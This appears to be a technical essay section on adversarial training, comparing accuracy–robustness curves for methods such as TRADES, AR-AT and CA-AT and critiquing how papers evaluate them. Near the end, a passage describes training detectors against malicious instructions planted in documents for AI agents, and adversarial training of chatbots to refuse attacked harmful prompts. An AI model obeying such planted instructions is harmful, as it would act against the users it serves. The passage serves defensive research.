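If one curve is above the other at every clean accuracy they share, by more than the noise, its method is better over that range. If the curves cross, neither method is better in general, and the useful result is where they cross. Consider two invented methods:

| Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, method A | Robust accuracy, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 52% | 50% |
| 85% | 48% | 47% |
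| 90% | 36% | 40% |

If we join each method's points with straight lines, the curves cross at 86 per cent clean accuracy. B is the better choice for someone who needs 90 per cent, and A is better for someone who can accept 80 per cent.

An area measure averages robust accuracy over a range of clean accuracies. Both methods average 46.0 from 80 to 90 per cent, but A's average is 1.5 points higher than B's from 80 to 85 and 1.5 points lower from 85 to 90. An area is a reasonable summary when the curves don't cross. When they do, the choice of range can determine which method scores higher, so it needs a justification from outside the experiment.

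*Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) argues for comparing methods at a fixed clean accuracy, since users want to know how much robustness they can get at the accuracy they need. It studies randomized smoothing, where papers usually compare methods at the same noise level. One baseline trained with noise of 1.00 had 45.90 per cent clean accuracy and an average proved radius of 0.492 when tested at that level. Testing it with noise of 0.80 improved both figures, to 47.00 per cent and 0.531, so comparing methods at 1.00 would have understated its performance.

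To compare mixed-loss models at equal clean accuracy, we can tune λ until each method reaches the target on validation data, or interpolate linearly between neighbouring points. Linear interpolation is a fair estimate because choosing between the two models at random does at least as well against an attacker who gets one attempt. Where the curve is steep, small errors in clean accuracy cause large errors in robust accuracy. At a slope of −4.4, an error of 0.3 points in clean accuracy shifts the comparison by 1.3 points of robust accuracy. Comparing clean accuracy at equal robust accuracy is more precise there.

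### Scores for single models

Papers often rank methods by adding clean and robust accuracy. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* uses their average, which gives the same ranking, and a score called NRR, whose values match the harmonic mean. The sum gives clean and robust accuracy equal weight, so it changes along a single curve and favors the method whose default setting is closest to the point where its sum is highest. The sum also makes it easy to read too much into small gaps. Suzuki and colleagues report a sum of 140.44 for their method, ARREST, and 140.40 for LBGAT, but the sampling error of one such sum is about 0.7.

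They also introduced ARDist, which measures a model's distance from a reference curve. For CIFAR-10, they fitted a cubic through the clean and robust accuracies of 22 existing models and ARREST. A model's score is the shortest distance from its point to that curve, positive if the point is above the curve and negative if below. ARREST scores 3.52 and LBGAT 2.71.

The shortest distance to the curve is hard to interpret because it mixes points of clean and robust accuracy. For ARREST, which has 90.24 per cent clean and 50.20 per cent robust accuracy, this distance is 3.52. It is more useful to report that ARREST has 12.3 points more robust accuracy than the published cubic gives at equal clean accuracy, or 4.0 points more clean accuracy at equal robust accuracy.

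The reference curve is a bigger problem. It joins different methods, mostly at one setting each, so no single method offers the trade-off it shows. Five of the 22 existing models have clean accuracy above 89.5 per cent, and four of those come from methods that lost 23 points or more of robust accuracy when Croce and Hein attacked them properly. Much of ARREST's 12.3-point lead is therefore over methods whose robustness was badly overstated.

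The cubic also peaks at 84 per cent clean accuracy and falls on both sides, though only one of the models used to fit it lies to the left of the peak. Under ARDist's definition, a model with 80 per cent clean and 50 per cent robust accuracy would score about 1.5, while TRADES scores 1.18 even though it is better on both measures, at 84.92 and 53.08 per cent.

Suzuki and colleagues provide better evidence in an appendix. They vary the penalty weight of TRADES and of a related method over 0.5, 1 and 6, and plot the results beside three settings of ARREST. ARREST has higher clean accuracy at similar robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Three settings make a sparse curve, but this comparison can distinguish a better method from one at a different position on the same curve.

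## Changing the robust term or the training radius

A sweep of λ keeps the robust loss formula and the training attack radius fixed. Changing either one gives a different family of models with its own curve. The best-known alternative formula is TRADES, from Zhang and colleagues, which penalizes a network when an attack changes its prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right.

### Natural error and boundary error

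An attack succeeds on an input in one of two cases. Either the model already gets the input wrong, so the attacker can leave it unchanged, or the model gets it right but the decision boundary is within ε. Zhang and colleagues therefore write

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the error rate on clean inputs. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly when clean but incorrectly under attack, which equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. In the TRADES paper, a wide CIFAR-10 network trained with a low weight on the TRADES penalty had 11.4 per cent natural error and 39.5 per cent boundary error under 20-step PGD. Using six times the weight raised natural error to 15.1 per cent and lowered boundary error to 28.3 per cent, so robust error, the sum of the two, fell by 7.5 points.

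Gradient descent needs a smooth substitute for both errors. For two classes, let f(x) be a score whose sign is the prediction. If an attack that changes x to x′ also changes the prediction, the product f(x)f(x′) is negative, and a loss such as max(1 − f(x)f(x′), 0) is above 1. The worst such loss for each input, averaged over inputs, is therefore an upper bound on the boundary error. This bound doesn't use the label, so it also counts misclassified inputs whose predictions an attack could correct, which boundary error leaves out.

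Zhang and colleagues tested the full bound on handwritten 1s and 3s. It exceeded the robust error by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, a gap they called very small. The robust error was only about 0.6 per cent, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it was meant to approximate.

With more than two classes, let p be the network's probabilities on the clean image and q its probabilities on the attacked one. The usual form of the loss is

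−log p_y + β · max KL(p ‖ q), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_k p_k (log p_k − log q_k)

The first term is the clean loss. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far q is from p, and the attacker chooses the perturbation that makes it largest. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, which would give PGD no direction to follow, so TRADES starts the attack from a slightly noisy copy. Zhang and colleagues write β as 1/λ, but their λ is not the mixing weight.

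### Stabilizing a prediction or correcting it

The difference log p_k − log q_k is the amount by which the attack lowers the log-probability of label k. For the true label, it is exactly the damage in the mixed loss, so for a given perturbation the two objectives are

mixed loss: −log p_y + λ · (log p_y − log q_y)

TRADES: −log p_y + β · Σ_k p_k (log p_k − log q_k)

The mixed loss penalizes the drop in the true label's log-probability under attack. TRADES averages this drop over all labels, weighting each label by the probability the model gives it on the clean input. The table compares the two penalties when there are only two labels, and its second row is the earlier logistic regression example.

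| Probability of the true label, clean → attacked | Damage to the true label | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 → 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 → 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.04 |
| 0.05 → 0.22 | −1.46 | 0.11 |

The two measures almost agree when the model is confident and right, because nearly all the weight in the average falls on the true label, but they disagree badly when it is confident and wrong. In the last two rows, the attacks start from the same wrong prediction and move the log-odds by the same amount in opposite directions. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy picks the third row, where the loss is 4.61, and training then pushes the network towards the true label. An attacker who maximizes the KL divergence picks the fourth row, where the perturbation raises the true label's probability, and training then pulls the attacked prediction back towards the original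 wrong one.

TRADES still has its clean loss to correct such errors, but the penalty counteracts it. In the fourth row, with β = 6, the penalty cancels just over half of the clean loss's gradient for any parameter that shifts both predictions equally. MART, a later method, uses a cross-entropy loss on the attacked image and multiplies the KL term by 1 − p_y, which concentrates the penalty on images the model misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. In a comparison by Waseda and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, MART had 82.15 per cent clean accuracy and 47.83 per cent under AutoAttack, against 81.25 and 48.54 for TRADES. The comparison has only one setting per method, so the two results could be points on the same accuracy–robustness curve.

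### Why β = 6 is not λ = 6/7

The two weights also lead to different endpoints. At λ = 1 the mixed loss still rewards the right label. The KL term alone ignores labels and, like damage alone, is zero for a network that gives every image the same probabilities. Such a network has 10 per cent accuracy on ten equally common classes. In the striped example from the first section, Zhang and colleagues note that TRADES tends towards the classifier that always answers "positive" as β grows. A sweep of β therefore has no natural upper limit, and a large enough value will ruin the model's accuracy.

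The value 6/7 comes from normalizing clean + 6 · robust, where the robust term is the full loss on the attacked image. The TRADES penalty is closer to the damage alone. On an image that the model classifies correctly with high confidence, β acts like λ, so β = 6 resembles λ = 6, which is well outside the range from 0 to 1 and would give the clean loss a weight of −5. The penalty is much weaker on other images. Dividing the KL divergence by the damage in the first three rows of the table and multiplying by 6 gives effective weights of 5.5, 1.2 and 0.15. No single λ reproduces all three, and the two methods also train on different attacked images.

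### The original TRADES sweep

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ten values of β and attacked each model with 20-step PGD at a radius of 0.031. These are seven of the ten.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
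| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.3. Going from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by only 6.0 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5.3. The middle of the curve is well above the line between its ends. A random choice between the models at β = 0.1 and β = 5 that matched the clean accuracy at β = 1 would guarantee 37.3 per cent robust accuracy, 7.3 points less than the model trained at β = 1. There was hardly any trade-off on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, where the whole sweep lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points.

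This sweep predates AutoAttack, and its robustness results are most suspect at the clean end, where the penalty weight is low. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* reports that gradient masking on CIFAR-100 was common at low weights and absent at a weight of 6.

The paper also does not show that the KL term gives a better curve than the mixed loss. With the wide network, TRADES at β = 1 had 88.64 per cent clean and 49.14 per cent robust accuracy, while the paper's implementation of the mixed loss from Kurakin and colleagues had 85.25 per cent clean and 45.89 per cent robust accuracy. But the paper reports the mixed loss at only one setting. Pure PGD training also looked worse than TRADES in the same table, but Rice and colleagues later reversed that ranking by stopping both methods early.

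### Pairing the scores

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, had already combined the mixed loss with a penalty on changed predictions. They weighted the clean and attacked cross-entropy equally, which worked better in their experiments than pure adversarial training. To this they added the squared difference between the network's scores, or logits, on the clean and attacked images. Their method has two weights to set, one balancing the clean and attacked losses and one on the penalty.

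The squared penalty is stricter than a KL divergence. If the clean and attacked images have the same scores, adding 1 to every score on the attacked image leaves its probabilities unchanged, so the KL divergence stays at zero but the squared penalty rises.

On MNIST, any pairing weight from about 0.2 to 1 gave similar results. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, weights from 0.5 to 1 mostly helped, while weights above 2 did no better than the mixture without pairing. At a weight of 0.5, accuracy under PGD rose from 44.4 to 46.9 per cent and clean accuracy fell from 96.9 to 96.2 per cent. On ImageNet, accuracy under targeted attacks rose from 3.9 to 27.9 per cent. But those attacks used at most ten steps, and Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye soon reduced the accuracy to 0.6 per cent with a longer attack.

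### Giving attacked images their own classes

TRADES and logit pairing both train the network to give similar outputs for an image and its attacked copy. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (Levi and Kontorovich, 2023) drops this requirement and gives attacked images their own classes, so the network has twenty outputs for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A clean image of a cat is labeled "cat" and an attacked one "attacked cat", and at test time either output counts as "cat". Levi and Kontorovich hope that two simple boundaries are easier to learn than one complicated boundary around both kinds of image.

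Training still uses a weighted sum of clean and attacked cross-entropy, so the weight on the attacked classes converts to λ as usual. Levi and Kontorovich swept this weight on a wide network and tested with AutoAttack at radius 8/255.

| Published weight | λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 96.81% | 18.40% |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 96.58% | 20.50% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 95.70% | 34.56% |
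| 1 | 0.50 | 95.01% | 40.08% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 93.52% | 42.97% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 93.24% | 44.47% |
| 6 | 0.86 | 92.76% | 44.80% |
| 8 | 0.89 | 92.56% | 45.91% |

Their ordinarily trained network had 95.43 per cent clean accuracy, so the first three settings beat it on both clean and robust accuracy. TRADES could not match these clean accuracies without losing almost all its robustness, and with a coefficient below 0.1 it did not learn robust models. However, the split-class method never reached the default TRADES model's 53.08 per cent robust accuracy. The two curves mostly cover different ranges of clean accuracy, and the split-class method is the better choice for someone who can give up only two or three points of it.

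A stronger baseline in the same paper is Generalist, which combines the parameters of one network trained for clean accuracy and another trained for robustness. It has 91.03 per cent clean and 52.91 per cent robust accuracy. Choosing at random between Generalist and the ordinary network, with the probabilities set to give 92.56 per cent clean accuracy, would guarantee about 34.5 per cent robust accuracy. The split-class network has 45.91 per cent robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy, so it keeps its advantage at the clean end of the curve in this comparison too.

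The robust figures may still be too high. At the default weight, accuracy was 54.61 per cent under PGD and 40.08 under AutoAttack, a gap of 14.5 points, compared with 2.5 for TRADES. The result also depends on whether the attacker knows the rule for merging the twenty outputs. Accuracy is 50.31 per cent against an attacker who ignores the rule and 47.82 against one who has to guess it. The sweep rightly uses an attacker who knows the rule, but an attack designed specifically for doubled outputs might reduce accuracy further.

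Training became unstable at weights above 10. Levi and Kontorovich attribute this to the emphasis on classes whose examples keep changing. If they did not divide the loss by its total weight, larger weights also raised the effective learning rate, and lowering the learning rate might have extended the curve.

### A smaller radius instead of a smaller weight

Lowering λ gives the robust term less weight but keeps the training attack at full strength, while lowering ε weakens the attack. In linear regression, both methods trace the same curve, but the models can be spaced very differently along it, as the toy problem from the first section shows.

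In that problem, the test attack can shift each weak feature by 0.04, twice its mean. A rule with a larger T relies more on the strong feature. Suppose training could minimize error rates directly. The best T at mixing weight λ is then ¼ · ln[(0.9 − λ)/(0.1 − λ)] for λ below 0.1. Above 0.1, the best rule does not use the weak features. Pure adversarial training at a radius r below 0.02 gives T = 1.10/(2 − 100r).

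| Rule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | λ at radius 0.04 | Radius at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.55 | 98.8% | 6.7% | 0 | 0 |
| T = 1 | 98.3% | 14.3% | 0.0851 | 0.0090 |
| T = 2 | 95.0% | 45.0% | 0.0997 | 0.0145 |
| T = 3 | 91.6% | 75.7% | 0.099995 | 0.0163 |
| Strong feature only | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.1 or more | 0.02 or more |

Getting the rule with T = 2 by adjusting λ requires setting λ correctly to about four decimal places, whereas a radius of 0.0145 is easy to find. At full strength the attack reverses the weak features, so the two losses push the model's use of them in opposite directions, and a small change in λ determines which loss prevails. A weaker attack only makes those features less reliable, so the trained model relies on them a little less. Cross-entropy would make the change with λ more gradual, but the example is a good reason to try changing the radius when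 the results jump during a sweep of λ.

If the training radius is lowered below the test radius, the network is never trained on perturbations between the two, so any robustness to them is extrapolation. With a low λ and the full test radius, training still includes these perturbations but penalizes errors on them less.

Radius sweeps also need care when training uses a fast, one-step attack. *SORA* describes networks that overfit to the perturbation size used in training. For one such network, accuracy under a one-step attack fell sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. This happens when the training radius is fixed and fairly large, so the models in a sweep may overfit only at the larger radii. Testing every model with a multi-step attack will reveal which ones have this problem.

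Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Overfitting or Underfitting?*, varied the training radius to compare training methods, including their own fast method, APART. At the default radius, a wide network trained with APART had 84.75 per cent clean accuracy and 51.10 per cent under PGD, while ten-step PGD training gave 86.43 and 47.12, so neither method was better on both measures. They then trained a smaller network with each method at every radius from 2/255 to 10/255, and APART's points lay above and to the right of the others. This is much better evidence for APART than the results at the default radius, although it rests on PGD alone.

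### AR-AT: two controls on one method

AR-AT, the method from Waseda and colleagues, adds a third term to the mixed loss, the distance between the network's internal representations of the clean and attacked images. The gradient of this term changes only the attacked representation, so the term doesn't pull the clean representation towards the attacked one. During training, clean and attacked images pass through separate batch-normalization layers because their statistics differ. At test time, the network uses only the batch-normalization layers for attacked images.

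AR-AT normally sets λ to the previous epoch's clean training accuracy. Waseda and colleagues also tried fixed values of λ on CIFAR-10 and tested the resulting models with 20-step PGD.

| λ | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | Wide network, clean | Wide network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 89.08% | 46.73% | 91.85% | 48.51% |
| 0.33 | 89.01% | 51.37% | 91.71% | 50.35% |
| 0.50 | 88.91% | 51.75% | 91.39% | 49.17% |
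| 0.67 | 88.55% | 52.12% | 91.48% | 49.01% |
| 0.91 | 87.55% | 52.27% | 90.80% | 49.46% |
| Automatic | 87.93% | 52.13% | 90.81% | 52.72% |

On the ResNet-18, the fixed weights trace a regular curve that spans only 1.5 points of clean accuracy. On the wide network, robust accuracy goes up and down. This may be partly because the sum of the two cross-entropy weights varies from 1.1 to 2 while the weight on the distance term stays the same, so λ is not the only thing that changes between runs.

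Because λ changes the trade-off so little, Waseda and colleagues recommend adjusting the training radius instead. They compare AR-AT with TRADES-AWP, a version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's parameters during training. They evaluate all these wide networks with AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255.

| Method | Training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES-AWP | 4/255 | 89.36% | 50.67% |
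| TRADES-AWP | 5/255 | 87.76% | 52.63% |
| TRADES-AWP | 6/255 | 86.79% | 53.92% |
| TRADES-AWP | 8/255 | 84.88% | 55.35% |
| AR-AT | 8/255 | 90.81% | 51.19% |
| AR-AT | 9/255 | 89.83% | 52.60% |
| LBGAT | 8/255 | 88.28% | 52.49% |

Halving the radius for TRADES-AWP lowers robust accuracy by 4.7 points and raises clean accuracy by 4.5. AR-AT at 9/255 matches the robust accuracy of TRADES-AWP at 5/255 with two points more clean accuracy, so its curve is better in that region. AR-AT also scores higher than LBGAT on both measures, but its 0.11-point lead in robust accuracy is much smaller than the variation between its training runs. Results at two radii don't show whether AR-AT could reach the 55 per cent robust accuracy that TRADES-AWP gets at 8/255.

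Much of AR-AT's gain comes from its one-way gradient and separate normalization layers. When Waseda and colleagues replaced its distance term with a KL divergence between predictions, a ResNet-18 reached 85.62 per cent clean and 48.58 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 81.25 and 48.54 for ordinary TRADES. Without the one-way gradient, clean accuracy fell to 82.13 per cent, and without the separate normalization layers it fell to 80.90. Robust accuracy rose slightly in both cases.

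### Weighted losses for language models

The mixed loss also works for text. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) used it to train a detector that removes planted instructions from documents before an AI agent reads them. Their weight α is the same as λ. They tried two robust terms. One applies PGD to the numerical representation of a malicious sentence, and the result may not correspond to any real sentence. The other uses paraphrases written by a language model, which are real text but not optimized against the detector. With paraphrases, the robust loss is no longer a worst case, so a paraphrase can have a lower loss than the original sentence.

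They tested the whole agent, measuring its success at users' tasks and the attacker's success rate. Raising α often made the agent considerably more secure but moderately less useful. Paraphrases tended to work somewhat better than PGD. The trade-off differed a good deal between kinds of task, so a weight chosen for banking may not suit travel booking.

Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests requires a different clean term, because an ordinary request has no single right answer. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) uses a KL divergence between the original model's answers and the trained model's answers on ordinary conversations. The robust term applies to harmful prompts after the attack has perturbed their numerical representations, and it rewards the model for making a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.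 Since the two terms use different prompts, their difference no longer measures damage. The clean term is still needed because the model could collapse into useless behaviour without it.

Hu and colleagues set the attack radius ε to infinity, so only the number of steps limits the attack. They vary this number and the weight on the clean term for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and plot robustness against the model's compliance with requests. Not every coefficient in such a loss controls this balance. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) reports that varying the strength of a penalty on the model's embeddings (its numerical representations of words) from 0 to 1 has little effect on usefulness or robustness.

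## Whether conflicting gradients make a fixed weight wasteful

A fixed λ combines the clean and robust gradients in the same proportions at every training step. Xue and colleagues argue that this wastes some of the accuracy and robustness a network could have, because the two gradients often point in different directions. Their method, Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training (CA-AT), keeps both losses but recomputes their weights at each step from the angle between the gradients. If they are right, another training procedure can beat the curve traced by sweeping λ, using the same network, data and attack.

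### Measuring the conflict

With g_c and g_a again the gradients of the clean and robust losses, Xue and colleagues measure conflict as

μ = ‖g_c‖ · ‖g_a‖ · (1 − cos(g_c, g_a))

μ is zero if the gradients are parallel or either one has vanished, and large if they are long and opposed. The paper interprets a small μ as a sign that both losses have nearly converged and that their gradients point in similar directions.

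They also prove that μ can grow at most with the square of the attack radius. For a small perturbation δ, the attacked gradient is approximately g_c + Hδ, where H describes how the parameter gradient changes with the pixels. Expanding the definition of μ gives

μ = ½‖g_a − g_c‖² − ½(‖g_a‖ − ‖g_c‖)² ≤ ½‖g_a − g_c‖² ≈ ½‖Hδ‖²

The bound is proportional to ε², so doubling ε multiplies it by four. For an ℓ∞ attack on an input with d dimensions, the paper states a bound proportional to d²ε², but the same argument gives one proportional to dε², which is tighter by a factor of d, or 3,072 on CIFAR-10.

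An upper bound on μ can rise without μ rising, so they also measured μ. They trained logistic regression at λ = 0.5 to tell handwritten 1s from 2s, with radii from 0.05 to 0.3. As the radius grew, μ rose almost quadratically, and clean and robust accuracy both fell. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, μ was lower under CA-AT than at λ = 0.5 or λ = 1.

But μ is positive even when the gradients barely disagree. In the earlier logistic regression step, the cosine between the two gradients is 0.975 and μ is 0.0017, yet a small step against either gradient lowers both losses. Under Waseda and colleagues' stricter definition, gradients conflict only if their inner product is negative.

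The handwritten-digit experiment also can't show that a fixed weight is wasteful. Logistic regression is convex, so minimizing the mixed loss exactly at λ = 0.5 gives a model that is Pareto optimal in the two training losses. No other way of combining the gradients can lower both losses further, however large μ becomes. The experiment shows only that a stronger attack makes the trade-off harsher.

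### How CA-AT changes the step

CA-AT has one setting, a threshold γ. Let φ be the cosine between the two gradients. If φ is above γ, the step uses the clean gradient alone. Otherwise it uses

g* = g_a + k·g_c, where k = (‖g_a‖ / ‖g_c‖) · [ γ√(1 − φ²) / √(1 − γ²) − φ ]

This k is just large enough to raise the cosine between g* and the clean gradient to γ. Xue and colleagues describe this changing factor as a weight on the robust loss, but in their equation it multiplies the clean gradient. Dividing by the total weight gives an equivalent λ of 1/(1 + k) for that step.

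The table shows this for γ = 0.8 and two gradients of equal length. Step length is relative to the length of either gradient.

| Cosine φ | Clean weight k | Equivalent λ | Step length | Robust loss after a small step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | clean gradient only | 0 | 1.00 | falls |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | falls |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1.44 | falls |
| 0 | 1.33 | 0.43 | 1.67 | falls |
| −0.6 | 1.67 | 0.38 | 1.33 | unchanged |
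| −0.9 | 1.48 | 0.40 | 0.73 | rises |
| −1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | no step |

Oddly, the step uses only the adversarial gradient at a cosine of exactly 0.8 and only the clean gradient just above it. Xue and colleagues justify the rule for cosines above 0.8 by arguing that clean accuracy should take priority when the conflict is mild. In the logistic regression example, where the cosine is 0.975, CA-AT would take the same step as ordinary training and increase the model's reliance on the weak feature.

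CA-AT also has a problem with the strongest conflicts, because its step raises the robust loss when the cosine between the gradients is below −0.6. An even mixture of two equally long gradients lowers both losses at every cosine above −1, so the fixed weight is the better compromise between −1 and −0.6.

CA-AT also changes the step length. When the cosine between the clean and robust gradients is zero, its step is 2.4 times as long as the step with a fixed weight of λ = 0.5. Xue and colleagues gave both methods the same learning rate, starting at 0.4, so their comparison varies the effective learning rate as well as the balance between the losses.

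### Robustness that depends on the attack

The main results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With γ = 0.8, CA-AT had 86.6 per cent clean accuracy, compared with 82.4 per cent for a fixed λ of 0.5. Under AutoPGD, the version of PGD that sets its own step size, CA-AT had 63.0 per cent accuracy at a radius of 8/255, compared with 40.0 per cent for the fixed λ. Gaining 23 points of robustness along with four points of clean accuracy would be extraordinary.

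The results at larger radii suggest that most of the robustness gain isn't real.

| Test radius | CA-AT, PGD | CA-AT, AutoPGD | λ = 0.5, PGD | λ = 0.5, AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 74.4% | 63.0% | 47.0% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | 73.1% | 55.6% | 42.5% | 24.9% |
| 24/255 | 71.9% | 48.9% | 40.5% | 19.6% |
| 32/255 | 70.3% | 44.6% | 38.8% | 15.9% |

At 32/255 the attacker can change every pixel value by an eighth of its full range, yet PGD lowers CA-AT's accuracy by only four points more than at 8/255. A PGD attack with too few or too small steps could produce such a flat line even on a sound network. But AutoPGD, which adjusts its steps, finds many more failures, and CA-AT keeps 44.6 per cent accuracy even under that attack at 32/255. Both patterns point to gradient masking. The fixed-weight network shows milder signs of it.

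An appendix to the 2024 paper reports results for stronger attacks on CA-AT at 8/255, but the tables include no AutoAttack result for λ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

| Test | CA-AT, γ = 0.8 | CA-AT, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| One-step attack | 76.5% | 77.8% |
| PGD | 74.4% | 70.2% |
| AutoPGD | 63.0% | 66.2% |
| Targeted AutoPGD | 40.0% | 28.4% |
| AutoAttack | 35.2% | 24.7% |

CA-AT's robust accuracy falls from 63 per cent under AutoPGD to 35 per cent under AutoAttack. For plain adversarial training of the same architecture, Waseda and colleagues reported 83.8 per cent clean accuracy and 42.4 per cent under AutoAttack. Training recipes differ between the papers, but CA-AT seems to make a different trade-off, with 2.8 points more clean accuracy and 7.3 points less robustness. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.9 increases clean accuracy by 3.5 points and lowers robustness by 10.5 points,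 much as lowering λ would.

In the paper's ℓ2 results, CA-AT and a fixed weight of λ = 0.5 are practically tied under targeted AutoPGD. As the radius rises from 0.5 to 2, accuracy falls from 53.6 to 9.0 per cent for CA-AT and from 53.3 to 8.8 per cent for the fixed weight. Under untargeted AutoPGD at radius 2, however, CA-AT appears to lead by 32 points. CA-AT also keeps its higher clean accuracy, so the tie under the targeted attack still counts in its favour.

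Xue and colleagues tried to rule out gradient masking with the gradient-free Square Attack. CA-AT had 73.4 per cent accuracy under it, against 68.1 for λ = 0.5. But their ordinarily trained network had 70.3 per cent, when it should have almost no robustness at 8/255. The attack was therefore too weak to rule out masking in the other networks.

They turned off the running averages in the batch normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal values, and this may have contributed. Without these averages, a network normally rescales each test image's values using the other images in its batch, so its predictions depend on how the test images are batched. This complicates attacks on both methods and could make results from different attack programs hard to compare.

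The main text of the 2025 conference version repeats the comparison under PGD and AutoPGD, and mentions AutoAttack only for CIFAR-100, where Xue and colleagues report a smaller advantage for CA-AT than on CIFAR-10. They usefully compare curves instead of single settings, with five values of λ and six of γ on CIFAR-10. Most of the CA-AT points lie above and to the right of the fixed-weight points. But the masking at γ = 0.8 and 0.9 is so severe that the CIFAR-10 curves are weak evidence until every point is tested with AutoAttack.

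### What happens where the gradients cancel

The theoretical argument for CA-AT rests on the extreme case g_a = −g_c, where an even mixture of the gradients is zero and training stops. Xue and colleagues describe this as getting stuck at a suboptimal point and say their update avoids it.

Suppose that the weighted gradients cancel over the whole training set at some λ between 0 and 1, so that (1 − λ)g_c + λg_a = 0. A small parameter change v alters the clean loss by about g_c·v and the robust loss by about

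g_a·v = −[(1 − λ)/λ] · g_c·v

The two changes have opposite signs, so to first order any small step that lowers one loss raises the other. A point where this holds is called Pareto stationary. Every smooth minimizer of the mixed loss is Pareto stationary, including the Pareto optimal models that a sweep is meant to find, so stopping at such a point is not in itself a failure.

A Pareto stationary point can still be a poor place to stop training, because a network with lower clean and robust losses may exist outside its immediate neighbourhood. To show that a fixed weight is wasteful, one would have to find such networks by another method and show that fixed-weight runs regularly miss them. Gradients that cancel on a single minibatch are even weaker evidence of waste, because the next minibatch has different gradients and training continues.

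CA-AT also gives g* = 0 in the extreme case, φ = −1, because the square root containing φ is zero and k equals ‖g_a‖/‖g_c‖. This result, shown in the last row of the table, holds for any γ and for gradients of any length.

Other methods for steering gradients behave the same way. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) gives the formulas for two popular ones from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) chooses the weighted average of the gradients with the smallest length. For two losses, this means recomputing λ at each step as

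λ = g_c·(g_c − g_a) / ‖g_c − g_a‖², limited to the range 0 to 1

If this average isn't zero, a small step against it lowers both losses. If it is zero, the point is Pareto stationary and MGDA stops. PCGrad starts from two conflicting gradients and removes from each the part that opposes the other:

g_c′ = g_c − (g_c·g_a / ‖g_a‖²) · g_a

It does the same to g_a and averages the results. For exactly opposite gradients, both corrected gradients are zero.

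MGDA can stop at any Pareto stationary point, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a particular trade-off. With a fixed λ, exact training can stop only where the lengths of the opposed gradients have the ratio (1 − λ)/λ, so changing λ changes where it can stop. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that MGDA can converge to any point on the Pareto set without explicit control, and that in practice it often learns much more slowly than other methods. *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures* (2022) applied MGDA to clean and robust losses to choose a network design. A single good compromise may be enough for that purpose, but MGDA is less useful for tracing a curve.

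### Fixed weights against specialised optimisers

Xin and colleagues ran the comparison needed to test this argument in their multi-task translation experiments. They compared a sweep of fixed weights with five specialised optimisers, including MGDA and PCGrad, using the same batch size, number of steps and candidate learning rates for both.

For French and Chinese, every specialised optimiser reached a point on the curve traced by the fixed weights. Xin and colleagues also recorded the weights that four of the optimisers assigned during training. In most runs these weights hardly changed, so the optimisers were in effect using a fixed mixture. For French and Romanian, the assigned weights were nearly equal, and the optimisers did worse on test data than the best fixed mixture.

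Xin and colleagues attribute the gains reported in earlier papers to poorly tuned baselines. Using a sparse grid of learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in results as changing the random seed, so repeating the runs with more seeds doesn't protect against this error. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, published error rates for MGDA ranged from 8.25 to 10.82 per cent, a wider gap than most of the claimed improvements.

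None of these experiments used adversarial training. The translation networks learned from fixed sentences, whereas attacked images change as the network does. The translation networks also didn't have to give the same answer to an input and its altered copy. A method that adjusts the gradients might also reach trade-offs on a non-convex part of the Pareto front, which no fixed weight can select. Still, CA-AT borrows its idea from multi-task learning, and the results there give good reason to expect that much of its advantage would disappear if the fixed-weight baseline were better tuned. In training for provable robustness, a tuned weighted sum has already beaten AdvIBP, which adjusts the two gradients.

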